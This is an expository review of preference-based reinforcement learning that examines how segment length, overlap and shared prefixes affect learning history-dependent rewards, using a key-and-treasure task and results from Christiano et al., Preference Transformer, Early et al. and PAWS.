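# Segment Length, Overlap and Shared Prefixes in Comparisons Used to Learn History-Dependent Rewards

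## How rewards are learned from comparisons, and when a reward depends on history

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that collect as much reward as possible. A reward function assigns a number to each step of the agent's behavior. Writing this function is easy for a game that keeps score but much harder for tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). Most people can still tell a good attempt at these tasks from a bad one, and preference-based reinforcement learning relies on that ability. People watch pairs of recorded behaviors and choose the one they prefer in each pair, and a learning algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain their choices.

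Learning a reward from comparisons is harder when the value of one event depends on another that happened much earlier. Someone who sees only a short clip may have no way of knowing about the earlier event, and the algorithm then can't learn the connection from their choices. Researchers disagree about how to choose clips so that people's choices reflect the connection.

### From choices to rewards

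A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode, where a state is the recorded information about the situation at a given step. A segment is a run of consecutive steps from a trajectory. Labelers, the people who compare segments, usually see them as video clips. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

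Getting from choices to numbers requires a model of how people choose. Christiano and colleagues took theirs from Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. Each segment has a score, which is the sum of the rewards of its steps, and the probability that a labeler prefers segment A to segment B is

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))], where R(A) = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) over the steps of A.

The probability that a person chooses A over B depends only on the difference R(A) − R(B). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 for A raises it to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88%, and a lead of 5 to more than 99%. The logit of this probability (the logarithm of the odds) equals the difference in scores exactly, so we can calculate the difference in summed reward from how often people choose A over B.

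In practice the reward function is a neural network, and training adjusts it until its predictions agree with the labels. The quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −Σ [μ(A) log P(A over B) + μ(B) log P(B over A)],

which runs over all the compared pairs. For a clear choice, μ is 1 for the preferred segment and 0 for the other. For a tie it is one half each, and pairs that a labeler could not compare drop out. Suppose the network gives A an 88% chance. If the labeler does choose A, the pair adds about 0.13 to the loss; if the labeler chooses B, it adds about 2.1, and training pushes the rewards of B's steps up and those of A's steps down. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that a labeler answers at random, since people slip even when one clip is far better. Once the network fits the choices, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains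 the agent on the rewards it computes.

The label applies to the sum of the rewards in a clip, so a single choice doesn't show which step earned it. The learning algorithm has to infer that by comparing many clips, a task known as credit assignment. The sum also gives every step the same weight, as if labelers didn't care when things happen within a clip, which is a doubtful assumption about how people judge. In *SP3O*, a method for training an agent directly on segment preferences, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) point out that most of the literature assumes the summed model even though people also respond to how good the final moment of a clip looks. Their choice model therefore adds an estimate of what would happen after the clip ends, but it doesn't account for what happened before the clip began.

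### Rewards with and without memory

The reward r(s, a) in the formula above is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes this as the key assumption of a reinforcement learning model, and most published work on segment length also assumes it.

Many ordinary goals cannot be expressed as a reward that depends only on the current state. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, no function of the state can assign this reward correctly. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove had already argued in the 1990s, in *Rewarding Behaviors*, that people often want to reward a course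 of behavior, and that a rule based only on the current state is unsuitable for this. Such a reward is history-dependent, but only relative to what the state records. If the state also records that coffee has been ordered and not yet served, the coffee reward becomes Markov.

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, put the missing entry into the mathematics as a hidden state h. The value of a trajectory is then

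V = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), with hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

The hidden state h starts every episode at a fixed value, h₀. At each step, the rule δ updates h from its old value and the current state and action, and the reward then depends on the updated h. The hidden state can represent a fact about the world that the record omits or something in the mind of the person watching, such as irritation at an earlier mistake, and the mathematics is the same for both. However, h may not influence events, so it cannot represent whether the agent has a key that physically opens a door, because having the key changes where the agent can go next.

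There are several ways to represent h. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) uses a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of internal states, moves between them as events occur, and gives rewards accordingly. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) has no explicit h. The reward at step t is a function of all the steps of the segment up to t, and the segment's score is a weighted sum of these rewards, with weights that a neural network also learns. If each reward depends only on the current step and all the weights are 1, the model reduces to the standard one. The model was fitted to real people's choices, which few others have done with a history-dependent reward. But its history starts at the first step of the segment, so earlier events cannot affect the computed reward.

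### Single events and interactions

For comparing designs it helps to divide the value of a trajectory into parts. Write xₜ for the state and action at step t. Then

V = Σ f(xₜ) + Σ g(xₜ, xᵤ), where the second sum runs over pairs of steps with t earlier than u.

The term f(xₜ) is the value of the event at step t by itself. The interaction term g(xₜ, xᵤ) is the part of the value that exists only because both the earlier and the later event occurred. Its lag is u − t, the number of steps between the two events. Under a Markov reward, every g is zero.

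Dividing a reward between f and g needs a convention, because many divisions give the same total. The interaction between two events compares four trajectories that differ only in whether the earlier and the later event occur. It is the value with both events, minus the value with only the earlier, minus the value with only the later, plus the value with neither. For example, if unordered coffee is worth 0.2 to its recipient, ordered coffee is worth 1, and ordering alone is worth nothing, then the delivery has a single-event value of 0.2 and its interaction with the order is worth 0.8. Some rewards would also need terms for three or more events, such as a reward given for an event only if two separate errands came before it. The hidden state h covers these too, but pairs are enough to show where the designs differ.

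### The key and the treasure

The running example is a small task from Early and colleagues. An agent moves around a square with sides of length 1, in steps of 0.1 with a little random noise, for at most 100 steps. The square has a key zone near the bottom and a treasure zone near the top. Each step in the treasure zone gives a reward of 1 if the agent has visited the key zone earlier in the episode, and 0 otherwise. The recorded state contains only the agent's position. In the notation above, h starts at 0, changes to 1 when the agent first enters the key zone, and stays at 1. An agent without the key can still enter the treasure zone and stay there, but it earns no reward.

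All the reward in this task comes from the interaction between visiting the key zone and later standing in the treasure zone, and either one alone is worth 0. An agent that picks up the key at step 10 and stands in the treasure zone from step 30 to step 49 collects a reward of 20, from twenty interactions with lags of 20 to 39 steps. The zones are 0.4 apart, so the shortest possible lag is about four steps, and the longest is limited only by the length of the episode.

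Suppose one five-step clip shows the agent in the treasure zone and another shows it in an empty corner. Under the choice model, a labeler who knows that the agent has the key should prefer the treasure clip more than 99% of the time, because the scores differ by 5. A labeler who knows that the agent does not have the key should be indifferent. The recorded positions are the same in both cases. If half the labels come from each kind of labeler, people choose the treasure clip about 75% of the time, and a Markov reward fitted to those labels gives the treasure zone roughly 0.22 per step. That figure is wrong whether or not the agent has the key, and collecting more labels of the same kind only makes the estimate more precise. Early and colleagues avoided the problem by giving their models the total value of whole trajectories, and their experiments support the use of long segments.

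### What it means to identify a reward

Choices identify a quantity if no other value of it would produce the same choice probabilities. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) state in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if two reward functions lead to the same preferences, no amount of preference data can distinguish them.

Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine a constant added to the reward of every step. If the constant is 5, two ten-step clips both gain 50, so the difference between their totals and the choice probabilities stay the same. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalized their learned rewards to an average of zero. If one clip has ten steps and the other eight, the same constant shifts the difference by 10, which changes the choice probabilities. What can be learned from people's choices therefore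 depends on which clips are compared, even with unlimited data and perfectly consistent labelers.

Skalse and colleagues showed that, for Markov rewards, unlimited comparisons between segments of every length determine the reward of every transition that can occur, if the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Comparisons between whole trajectories determine less, because reward can move from one step to another in ways that change the total of every trajectory by the same amount. Skalse and colleagues left open what happens when segments have a minimum or maximum length, as they do in any actual study. Because the result assumes Markov rewards, it does not cover the example of keys and treasures.

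When a reward depends on history, the data can also fail to distinguish it from a memoryless one. In the running example, a memoryless alternative could give 1 for every step in the treasure zone, whether or not the agent has the key. If the agent that produced the recordings always fetched the key first, the two reward functions assign the same value to every recorded trajectory. They therefore predict the same choice for every pair, and more labels would not help tell them apart.

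Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, prove a close counterpart for data that consist of observed trajectories without comparisons. In their example, a freight planner avoids a route for one period after each late delivery on it. The planner's records cannot show whether lateness carries over into the next period, because the planner never ships on that route then. Murjani and Patel show that in such a case the data do not change the odds between a model with memory and a model without it, even if the records cover every state that the memory can be in. One shipment sent right after a late delivery would test whether lateness carries over, and for a given pair of models their algorithm finds the missing experiment. For the treasure task, the missing experiment is a trajectory that enters the treasure zone without the key. With comparisons,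 a labeler must also judge that trajectory against another, knowing that the key is missing.

### What a designer of comparisons can choose

A designer who has the recordings, or can make new ones, controls three features of the comparisons. The first is segment length, which can range from a single step to a whole trajectory. The second is overlap, meaning whether segments from the same trajectory share steps. Assmus and colleagues, for instance, cut theirs end to end with no overlap. The third is whether the two sides of a comparison share a prefix, meaning the steps before a chosen point. In a shared-prefix comparison, the two trajectories are identical up to a branch point and differ in their continuations, the steps after it.

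A common prefix is a stronger condition than a common starting state. Starting both sides from the same state goes back at least to Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, in which an expert compared short runs of two policies (rules for choosing actions). Christiano and colleagues dropped this requirement because they did not assume they could reset the environment to any state. For a Markov reward, the starting state is the only part of the history that matters. But in the treasure task, two runs can start from the same recorded position, one with the key and one without, and only a common prefix guarantees that h is the same on both sides.

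Some researchers favor many short segments because people find it hard to compare long trajectories reliably (*PAWS*, 2026), and because many short comparisons yield more information than a few long ones of the same total length. Others favor segments long enough to contain both the earlier and the later event, up to the whole trajectory if necessary, since labelers cannot respond to a connection if they see only half of it. Those who prefer shared prefixes would show or fix the same history on both sides, compare what follows, and then repeat the comparison after a different history to see whether the preference changes.

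## The case for short segments

Clips of a second or two became common after Christiano and colleagues used them in 2017. Some earlier researchers, including Riad Akrour and colleagues, had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues argued that short clips make better use of a labeler's time, and their experiments support this for rewards with little or no memory. If a reward depends on events further back, the argument also requires adding the relevant part of the history to the state.

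### What an hour of labeling buys

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games without showing them the true reward. Clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, and 1.7 seconds for the games, or 25 steps. People compared 700 pairs of clips for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours. The 5,500 pairs contain at most 275,000 steps of play, about half a percent of the 50 million steps on which each Atari agent trained.

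With 700 labels, the agents in the robot tasks nearly matched agents that learned from the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. Agents improved substantially on most games, but training on people's labels often worked only as well as training on 40% fewer labels from a program that always chose the clip with more true reward.

Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues in less than ten times as much human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long. The experiments differed in more than clip length. Akrour and colleagues worked on smaller tasks and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-written features, so they had less to learn from each label. Still, short clips are cheap to label. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels take about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum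 wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

When each label takes only a few seconds, a designer can also keep collecting labels as the agent's behavior changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the true one, because the agent's behavior moved away from what the early clips showed. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score, keeping the ball in play endlessly.

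A label on a short clip is also easier to interpret. If someone prefers one 25-step clip to another, the reason lies somewhere in those 50 steps, whereas a preference between two full Atari games could come from any of several thousand steps.

Assmus and colleagues compared short segments with whole trajectories, keeping the total number of steps shown to the judge fixed. They trained simulated robots using segments of 5, 20 and 50 steps, and using three other methods that compare whole trajectories. As episodes grew longer, the segment-trained agents held steady or improved, while the others often got worse. At the longest episode length, at least one of the three segment lengths beat every other method in each environment. Similarly, when they trained a language model to write less toxic text, comparing single sentences worked better as the texts got longer, while comparing whole texts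 worked less well.

These results assume a judge that human labelers could not match. In the robot tasks, a program answered each question 50 times, so the share of each answer gave a good estimate of its probability. The program also knew how much reward the agent would collect after the clip ended. The reward in these tasks was Markov. In the language task, another program scored each sentence for toxicity without seeing the sentences before it, so it would have counted a remark as harmless if the remark was cruel only in context. The methods also differed in ways other than segment length.

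### How short is too short

Single-step clips, the shortest possible, work badly. When Christiano and colleagues used them in the robot tasks, with 700 labels generated by their program, performance dropped sharply. They concluded that single frames would need many more comparisons to match the results from longer clips. Single frames also save little time, because people compare two short clips nearly as fast as two still images.

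Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, labelers needed a while just to understand the situation, so cutting the clips further saved little time. With longer clips, the time they took to answer rose roughly linearly with length. The researchers tried to choose the shortest length at which this linear relationship held.

A hypothetical example shows why this rule is sensible. Suppose a labeler needs three seconds to compare any pair of clips up to 1.5 seconds long, and two more seconds for each additional second of clip length. Cutting the clips to half a second saves no time and leaves less to judge. Lengthening them to 15 seconds raises the time to 30 seconds, in which the labeler could have compared ten pairs of 1.5-second clips. A 15-second clip contains ten times as many frames as a 1.5-second clip but is less than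 ten times as helpful, so the ten short comparisons are a better use of the time.

Later experiments also found that single steps are too short, but their results differ on how much further length helps. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) found that longer segments worked better than single steps for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and suggested that longer segments provide more context. In their benchmark tests, however, the segments were compared by a program that added up the true reward, which does not require context. Longer segments probably helped because each label gave information about more steps. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) generated artificial labels for segments of 1 to 20 steps. Longer segments improved performance a lot in some of their tests and made little or no difference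 in others.

Assmus and colleagues tested segment lengths from 5 to 40 steps on a simulated running robot and found that the best length grew with the total number of steps the judge could view. They argue that very short segments force the judge to guess what follows, while long ones leave too few comparisons to average out chance. When the judge can view only a small number of steps, the second problem matters more and short segments work better.

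All of these tests used Markov rewards, and the rule of Christiano and colleagues doesn't account for the time between related events. A 25-step clip can't contain two interacting events 30 steps apart, no matter how many clips a person can compare in an hour. The finding that longer clips help less per frame may not hold for a reward that depends on such interactions, because the frames that extend a clip to include the earlier event could be more useful than all the others.

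The instructions to labelers had a similar effect. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip. For the games, they added that it didn't matter how the agent had got into its situation, for instance whether it had more lives or had reached a later level. This is reasonable when clips start from different situations, since otherwise people might reward an agent for good luck before the clip began. But in the treasure task, a labeler who follows these instructions has to ignore whether the agent picked up the key before the clip, even if they know.

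### Putting history into the state

Supporters of short clips can reply that the designer should add the missing history to the state, as in the coffee example. Christiano and colleagues did this for Atari, where their reward model computed the reward at each step from the last four frames. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, and a few consecutive frames show both. For settings where the observations leave out more, they suggested in a footnote that a recurrent neural network could model a reward that depends on the whole sequence so far, but they did not test this. Such a network has an internal memory that it updates at every step, much like the hidden state h.

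In the treasure task, the designer could add an entry to the state for whether the agent has the key. Standing in the treasure zone with the key would then have its own value, and the lag would no longer matter. Even one-step clips would be enough if the labeler could also see the new entry, perhaps as a symbol in the corner of the video.

This works when the designer knows which earlier events matter, can detect them automatically, and can show them to the labeler. It also works when the events are close enough together to fit in a short window of frames, as with the direction of a moving ball.

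A fixed window fails when the lag is longer than the window. Four frames at 15 steps per second cover about a quarter of a second and allow for lags of up to three steps, but even the shortest lag in the treasure task is longer. A window of 100 steps would cover the whole episode, but it would replace two position coordinates with 200 numbers. The network would have to learn, from perhaps a few hundred labels, that only one fact about those numbers matters.

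Adding a specific entry doesn't work when nobody knows what to add, which is common when people can't write down what they want. The relevant history may even be in the labeler's mind, such as irritation at an earlier mistake, which no sensor can record.

A recurrent network does not need anyone to name the important event in advance, but it still learns from the labels. If it processes only the clip, as *Preference Transformer* does, it misses anything that happened earlier. The designer could instead run the network from the start of the episode and ask people about a short clip at the end. The network's input would then include the visit to the key zone, but it would learn to use this information only if people's choices varied with it. The designer would therefore still have to make sure that labelers know about the key and feel free to take it into account.

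### Games in which short clips caused trouble

Christiano and colleagues themselves reported a case where short clips may have been a problem. In Qbert, where the player changes the color of blocks by jumping on them, the agent trained on labels from people never learned to beat the first level. They suggested that short clips of this game can be confusing and hard to evaluate. With labels from their program, the agent eventually came close to the level of one trained on the true reward. The clips therefore contained enough information for a perfect judge, but people probably had trouble reading them. The researchers had expected some difficulty of this kind, since they asked contractors to play each game for five minutes before judging it.

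In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) kept the 25-step clips, the four-frame reward model and the instruction to judge only what the clip showed. They used up to 6,800 labels per game, about nine hours of work at their rate of 750 labels an hour. Their agents began by imitating recordings of an expert player, and on Qbert, human labels worked about as well as labels from a program. Clip length alone therefore can't explain the earlier failure, though the expert's recordings may have supplied information the labels lacked.

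They also checked whether a reward learned from short clips is accurate over longer periods by comparing it with the game's true reward over 25 steps and over 1,000 steps, which is more than a minute of play. On Qbert, the reward learned from people missed small differences over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but it matched the true reward well over 1,000 steps. This is good evidence for short clips when the value of a long stretch is the sum of its parts, since small errors matter less as the stretch gets longer.

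Seaquest comes closer to the key and the treasure. The player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, and collects divers, who have to reach the surface. Ibarz and colleagues reported that their agents did not learn to surface, and gave two reasons. The penalty for ending a game was too small compared with the extra shooting time an agent got by staying down, and the preferences did not capture how much more collecting all the divers and surfacing was worth than shooting enemies. A label records which clip is better but not by how much. Nobody tested whether longer clips that showed both the collection and the return would have helped.

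### The lengths that later researchers used

*PEBBLE* used one-second clips in its experiments with human trainers. Lee and colleagues, who did the labeling themselves, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, while Christiano and colleagues had used 900. Much of the reduction probably came from a better learning algorithm, which reused old experience and let the agent explore before anyone gave feedback. A backflip also suits short clips well because it takes little time, and the robot's position and speed at each moment are enough to tell whether it is turning the right way.

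*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for methods of this kind, uses segments of 50 steps for walking robots and 25 steps for robot arms. It lists segment length with training settings such as the learning rate and batch size, and its study of design decisions covers which pairs to show and when to ask for labels, but not segment length. Its simulated teachers judge by a Markov reward. One, which is short-sighted, gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it. The first step of a 50-step segment then counts for less than 1% as much as the last, compared with 39% in a 10-step segment. If people judge this way, the standard model, which weights all steps equally, describes them better when segments are short.

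Reviews differ on how settled the question is. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) calls the choice of length challenging, because shorter clips give finer feedback but interrupt people more often. It suggests letting trainers or the agent adjust the length as they go. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, write simply that segments take less effort to judge than full trajectories. They also describe a method that randomly crops labeled segments and keeps the original label, assuming the preference would not change. This is a fair assumption for many Markov rewards, but in the treasure task a crop could remove the visit to the key zone and leave a label that no longer makes sense.

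The choice model has changed little in some of the newest work. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on the preferences of several teachers with conflicting goals, and still treats each teacher's preference as depending on a sum of Markov rewards over the segment. Segment lengths vary more. *PAWS* uses 64-step segments. In one test, it trained a model on 500 preferences between segments of that length, then used the model to improve the agent with segments of 64, 32, 16 and 8 steps. The success rate fell with each cut. The labels were the same every time, so the loss came from how the agent used them. Even a designer who collects suitable labels can therefore lose some of their value by cutting segments too short afterwards.

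*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) offers some support for using excerpts instead of whole recordings. In an experiment on aggressive and timid driving, people compared complete drives of 2,040 to 12,407 steps in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The researchers then used only excerpts of the drives to compute how well a reward function agreed with these preferences. Excerpts of 500 steps or more gave results comparable to the full drives. Driving style probably shows throughout a race, so an excerpt can represent the whole drive, but it could miss a single event like picking up a key. The preferences also came from people who had seen entire drives. Even in this favorable case, the excerpts needed 500 steps, twenty times as many as in an Atari clip.

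## The case for long segments and whole trajectories

A labeler who watches an episode of the treasure task from its first step sees whether the agent visits the key zone. The learning algorithm receives the same recording, so a reward model with memory can learn how that visit affects the labeler's preferences without the designer adding anything to the state.

Labelers also don't have to guess what happens next when they compare whole trajectories, because the recordings run to the end of the episode. Assmus and colleagues, whose choice model includes this guess, give the example of two clips that show a robot at the same average distance from its goal. They say people would prefer the clip in which the robot is getting closer.

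The case for long segments and whole trajectories depends on whether people can judge long recordings and whether a model can recover a history-dependent reward from their labels. Early and colleagues tested whether a model can do this, using labels from a program instead of people.

### Recovering a hidden reward from whole episodes

Each label in their experiments was the return of a whole episode, meaning its total reward, which the program calculated from the true reward function. Nobody compared anything. From these totals alone, the model had to work out what each step was worth. Machine learning researchers call this kind of problem multiple instance learning, because each label belongs to a collection of items and the model has to infer the value of each item. Training reduced the squared error

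loss = Σ [G − Σ r̂(sₜ, aₜ, ĥₜ₊₁)]²,

where G is the true return of an episode, the inner sum runs over its steps, and the outer sum runs over all episodes. The hats mark the model's estimates of the reward and the hidden state.

To estimate the hidden state, Early and colleagues compared three versions of a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that carries a small set of numbers from step to step and learns what to keep, change or erase. The Embedding Space LSTM reads the whole episode and predicts the return from the final hidden state. It doesn't predict rewards directly, so the researchers took each step's reward to be the change in predicted return when the network reads that step. The Instance Space LSTM predicts a reward at every step and adds the rewards up. The CSC (concatenated skip connection) Instance Space LSTM does the same, but also passes the current step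 straight to the part of the network that predicts the reward, so the hidden state only has to carry information about the past. As a baseline, they trained a memoryless network that predicts each reward from the current step alone, like the standard reward model.

They tested the models on five tasks. In four of them, the agent moves for 100 steps around the square from the running example, and the recorded state contains only its position. Key is the running example. In Timer, each step in the treasure zone gives a reward of −1 up to step 50 and +1 after that. In Moving, the treasure zone slides left and right, and the state doesn't include its location. In Charger, each step in the bottom strip of the square adds 0.02 to a charge, up to a maximum of 1, and each step in the treasure zone gives a reward equal to the current charge. Until the charge is full, each charging step therefore has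 an interaction of 0.02 with every later step in the treasure zone. The fifth task, Lunar Lander, is larger, with episodes of up to 500 steps. A spacecraft has to spend 50 steps on a landing pad, then take off and hover above it.

For each task in the square, the researchers generated 5,000 episodes by choosing actions at random, discarding episodes whose type of outcome had already become too common. In the Key task, the agent never found the key in a quarter of the episodes, found the key but not the treasure in another quarter, and found both in the right order in the remaining half. Since the agent moved at random, some of the episodes without the key probably passed through the treasure zone. Those episodes provide the comparison needed to learn whether reaching the treasure zone is rewarded without the key.

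On Key, the models made the following mean squared errors on episodes that they had not seen in training:

| Model | Error in the return | Error in the reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless network | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| Embedding Space LSTM | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| Instance Space LSTM | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| CSC Instance Space LSTM | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The memoryless network's typical error in predicting the return, found by taking the square root, was about 2.8, or nearly three steps' worth of treasure. The CSC version's was about 0.6. The Embedding Space LSTM predicted returns best, but its rewards for single steps were almost as inaccurate as the memoryless network's. A model can therefore predict the total accurately and still assign reward to the wrong steps. Across the five tasks, the CSC version was the best on average at predicting both returns and rewards.

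A simpler test isolated the effect of memory. Early and colleagues made short sequences in which each item has a value that counts only while a switch is on. The memoryless network did well when every item recorded the switch's position, but failed when the items recorded only the moments when someone pressed it. In that case, the LSTMs had to keep track of the position themselves. The underlying reward was the same in both cases, and as with the coffee reward, whether it was Markov or history-dependent depended on what the state recorded.

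The researchers then trained agents on the learned rewards and gave them the learned hidden state as an additional input, because an agent that sees only its position can't tell whether to go to the key or to the treasure. Agents that received the true reward without the hidden state did poorly. Among the learned models, the CSC version produced the best agents, which came close to agents with both the true reward and the true hidden state, and beat them on Timer and Lunar Lander. On Lunar Lander, agents trained with each of the three LSTMs learned to stay on the pad for the full time. Only those trained with the CSC version reliably learned to hover afterwards, which is the part of the task whose reward depends on the earlier landing. At their best, they earned around 200 for hovering, while the others earned almost nothing for it.

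These results show that whole episodes can contain enough information to recover a reward with a long memory, but the conditions were favorable. The researchers knew that two numbers were enough to describe the hidden state in every task, and they set its size accordingly. The Lunar Lander recordings came from agents that had trained on the true reward, so they contained skilled behavior that a designer without a reward function would not have had. Even then, many training runs on that task got stuck, and the published errors cover only the best five of ten models.

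The labels were the most favorable condition in the experiments, because a return shows how good an episode was and a comparison doesn't. Early and colleagues acknowledge that returns are easy to learn from, and they leave comparisons and labels from people to future work. They tested imperfect labels by swapping the returns of some episodes. On almost every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the CSC version did as badly as the memoryless network did with perfect labels. But random swaps don't resemble every human error. For example, someone who has forgotten the key by the end of a long episode would make the same mistake repeatedly.

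### Fitting a memory to people's choices

Kim and colleagues trained on comparisons made by people instead of returns supplied by a program. Their model, *Preference Transformer*, scores a segment by the weighted sum Σ wₜ r̂ₜ, where r̂ₜ is the history-dependent reward at step t and wₜ is its weight. A transformer is a neural network that learns how much each step should draw on information from other steps. The first part of the model uses only the current and earlier steps to compute information about the history at each step. A final layer turns this information into rewards and uses the whole segment to compute the weights. Because the weights add up to 1, the score is a weighted average, and a single step can determine it if its weight is large enough.

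Kim and colleagues used existing recordings of simulated robots that crossed mazes, hopped, walked, lifted a cube or placed a can in a bin. For each set of recordings, they compared between 100 and 1,000 pairs of segments themselves. Each segment had 100 steps and lasted three seconds. At that speed, a full episode of the treasure task would also take three seconds to watch and a Lunar Lander episode would take 15, so whole trajectories do not always take long to show.

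They fitted three reward models to the same comparisons: a Markov reward, the CSC version of the LSTM from Early and colleagues, and their own model. Then they trained agents on the learned rewards. For the mazes and the walking robots, a score of 0 corresponds to random behavior and 100 to an expert; for the robot arm, the score is the percentage of successful attempts. They repeated the experiment with labels from a program that added up the benchmark's own reward, and the average scores were as follows:

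| Task | Labels from | Markov reward | LSTM | Preference Transformer | Agent trained on the benchmark's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | People | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Mazes | Program | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | People | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Hopping and walking | Program | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | People | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |
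| Robot arm | Program | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 | 78.6 |

When trained on human labels, Preference Transformer scored highest in all three groups of tasks. It more than doubled the score of the Markov reward in the mazes and nearly matched agents trained on the benchmark's own reward in hopping and walking. Its advantage on the robot arm was small.

### Memory or unequal weights

Unlike the standard model, Preference Transformer lets rewards depend on earlier steps and gives steps unequal weight. Kim and colleagues did not test the two models needed to separate these effects, one with unequal weights and no memory, and a version of the same transformer with memory and equal weights.

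The LSTM comes closest to isolating the effect of memory, because it has a memory but weights all steps equally. With human labels, it beat the Markov reward by about 4 points in the mazes and 9 in hopping and walking, and did worse on the robot arm. This seems to suggest that memory contributes little and that most of the benefit comes from weighting steps unequally. But the LSTM's results were erratic, and it may simply have been hard to train on a few hundred comparisons. It doubled the Markov reward's score on one set of maze recordings, made no difference on another from a maze of the same size, and scored zero on a third.

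The experiment with the program is more revealing because its labels came from a Markov reward with equal weights, so they contained neither memory nor unequal weighting for a model to discover. Preference Transformer still scored 50 in the mazes, against 26 for the Markov model. Kim and colleagues suggest that access to the history helps it learn a reward that guides the agent better, even when the labels don't depend on history. If so, much of its advantage with labels from people could have the same origin. The scores also measure success by the benchmark's reward, which is Markov, so a model could perfectly capture how people's judgments depend on history without scoring any higher.

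*PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) kept the backward-looking transformer but replaced the layer that computes the weights with two small networks, one to estimate each reward and one to estimate how uncertain it is. Both versions were trained on labels carried over from other robot-arm tasks, and about three quarters of the labels were correct. The modified version succeeded 78% of the time and the original 71%. The weighting layer was therefore dispensable in these tests, although the uncertainty estimate was designed to cope with wrong labels and may have made up for the layer's loss. The true rewards were again those of the benchmark, so the comparison can't show whether the remaining memory was useful as memory.

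The best evidence for memory comes from a task with no benchmark reward. Kim and colleagues used 300 comparisons to teach the hopping robot to do two backflips in a single jump, which an agent with a Markov reward failed to learn. A reward for a double backflip has to distinguish the second rotation from the first, and a model can do this if it has seen the first. The agent trains on the rewards r̂ₜ and never receives the weights, so memory is more likely than the weights to explain the result. But both rotations happen within one jump, so the test provides little evidence about events that are far apart.

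Withholding the weights from agents also creates a risk. The weights depend on the whole segment, so they can capture an interaction that r̂ₜ misses. In the treasure task, suppose that r̂ₜ is 1 for every step in the treasure zone, with or without the key. If a segment includes a visit to the key zone, the model can put its weight on the treasure steps, and the score is high. If it doesn't, the model can put its weight on steps elsewhere, and the score is close to 0. The model would then predict people's choices well, but an agent trained on r̂ₜ alone would earn full reward without the key. Kim and colleagues didn't test a task of this kind. To rule the problem out, a designer could inspect the rewards on hand-designed trajectories, as Early and colleagues did. They found that on Key, their model gave reward in the treasure zone only after a visit to the key zone.

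### Training on segments and scoring single steps

Supporters of long segments also have to explain why step-by-step credit often gets worse as segments grow. *PAWS* traces this to a mismatch between how researchers train a model and how they use it. A comparison constrains only the sum of rewards over a segment, but most algorithms use the model's rewards for single steps. Suppose a five-step segment should have a total reward of 5. Rewards of 1 for every step fit this total, and so do a reward of 9 for the first step and −1 for each of the others. Both predict the same choices, but an agent would learn very different things from them.

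*PAWS* weights whole segments instead of single steps. It learns an advantage, a measure of how much better an action is than the agent's usual behavior in the same state, and adds up the advantages over each segment. The agent then imitates the recorded actions, and every action in a segment gets the same weight, exp(A/λ), where A is the segment's total advantage and λ controls how selective the imitation is. If λ is 1, a segment with a total advantage of 2 gets about seven times the weight of a segment with a total of 0.

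The researchers trained the advantage model on 500 comparisons of 64-step segments in each of ten robot-arm tasks. When the agent learned from whole segments, it succeeded about 78% of the time. When it used the same kind of model one step at a time, it succeeded 67% of the time with a memoryless network and 63% with a transformer. Shortening the segments from which the agent learned, with the transformer unchanged, reduced success from 78.2% at 64 steps to 75.8% at 32, 69.9% at 16 and 64.3% at 8, almost as low as with single steps.

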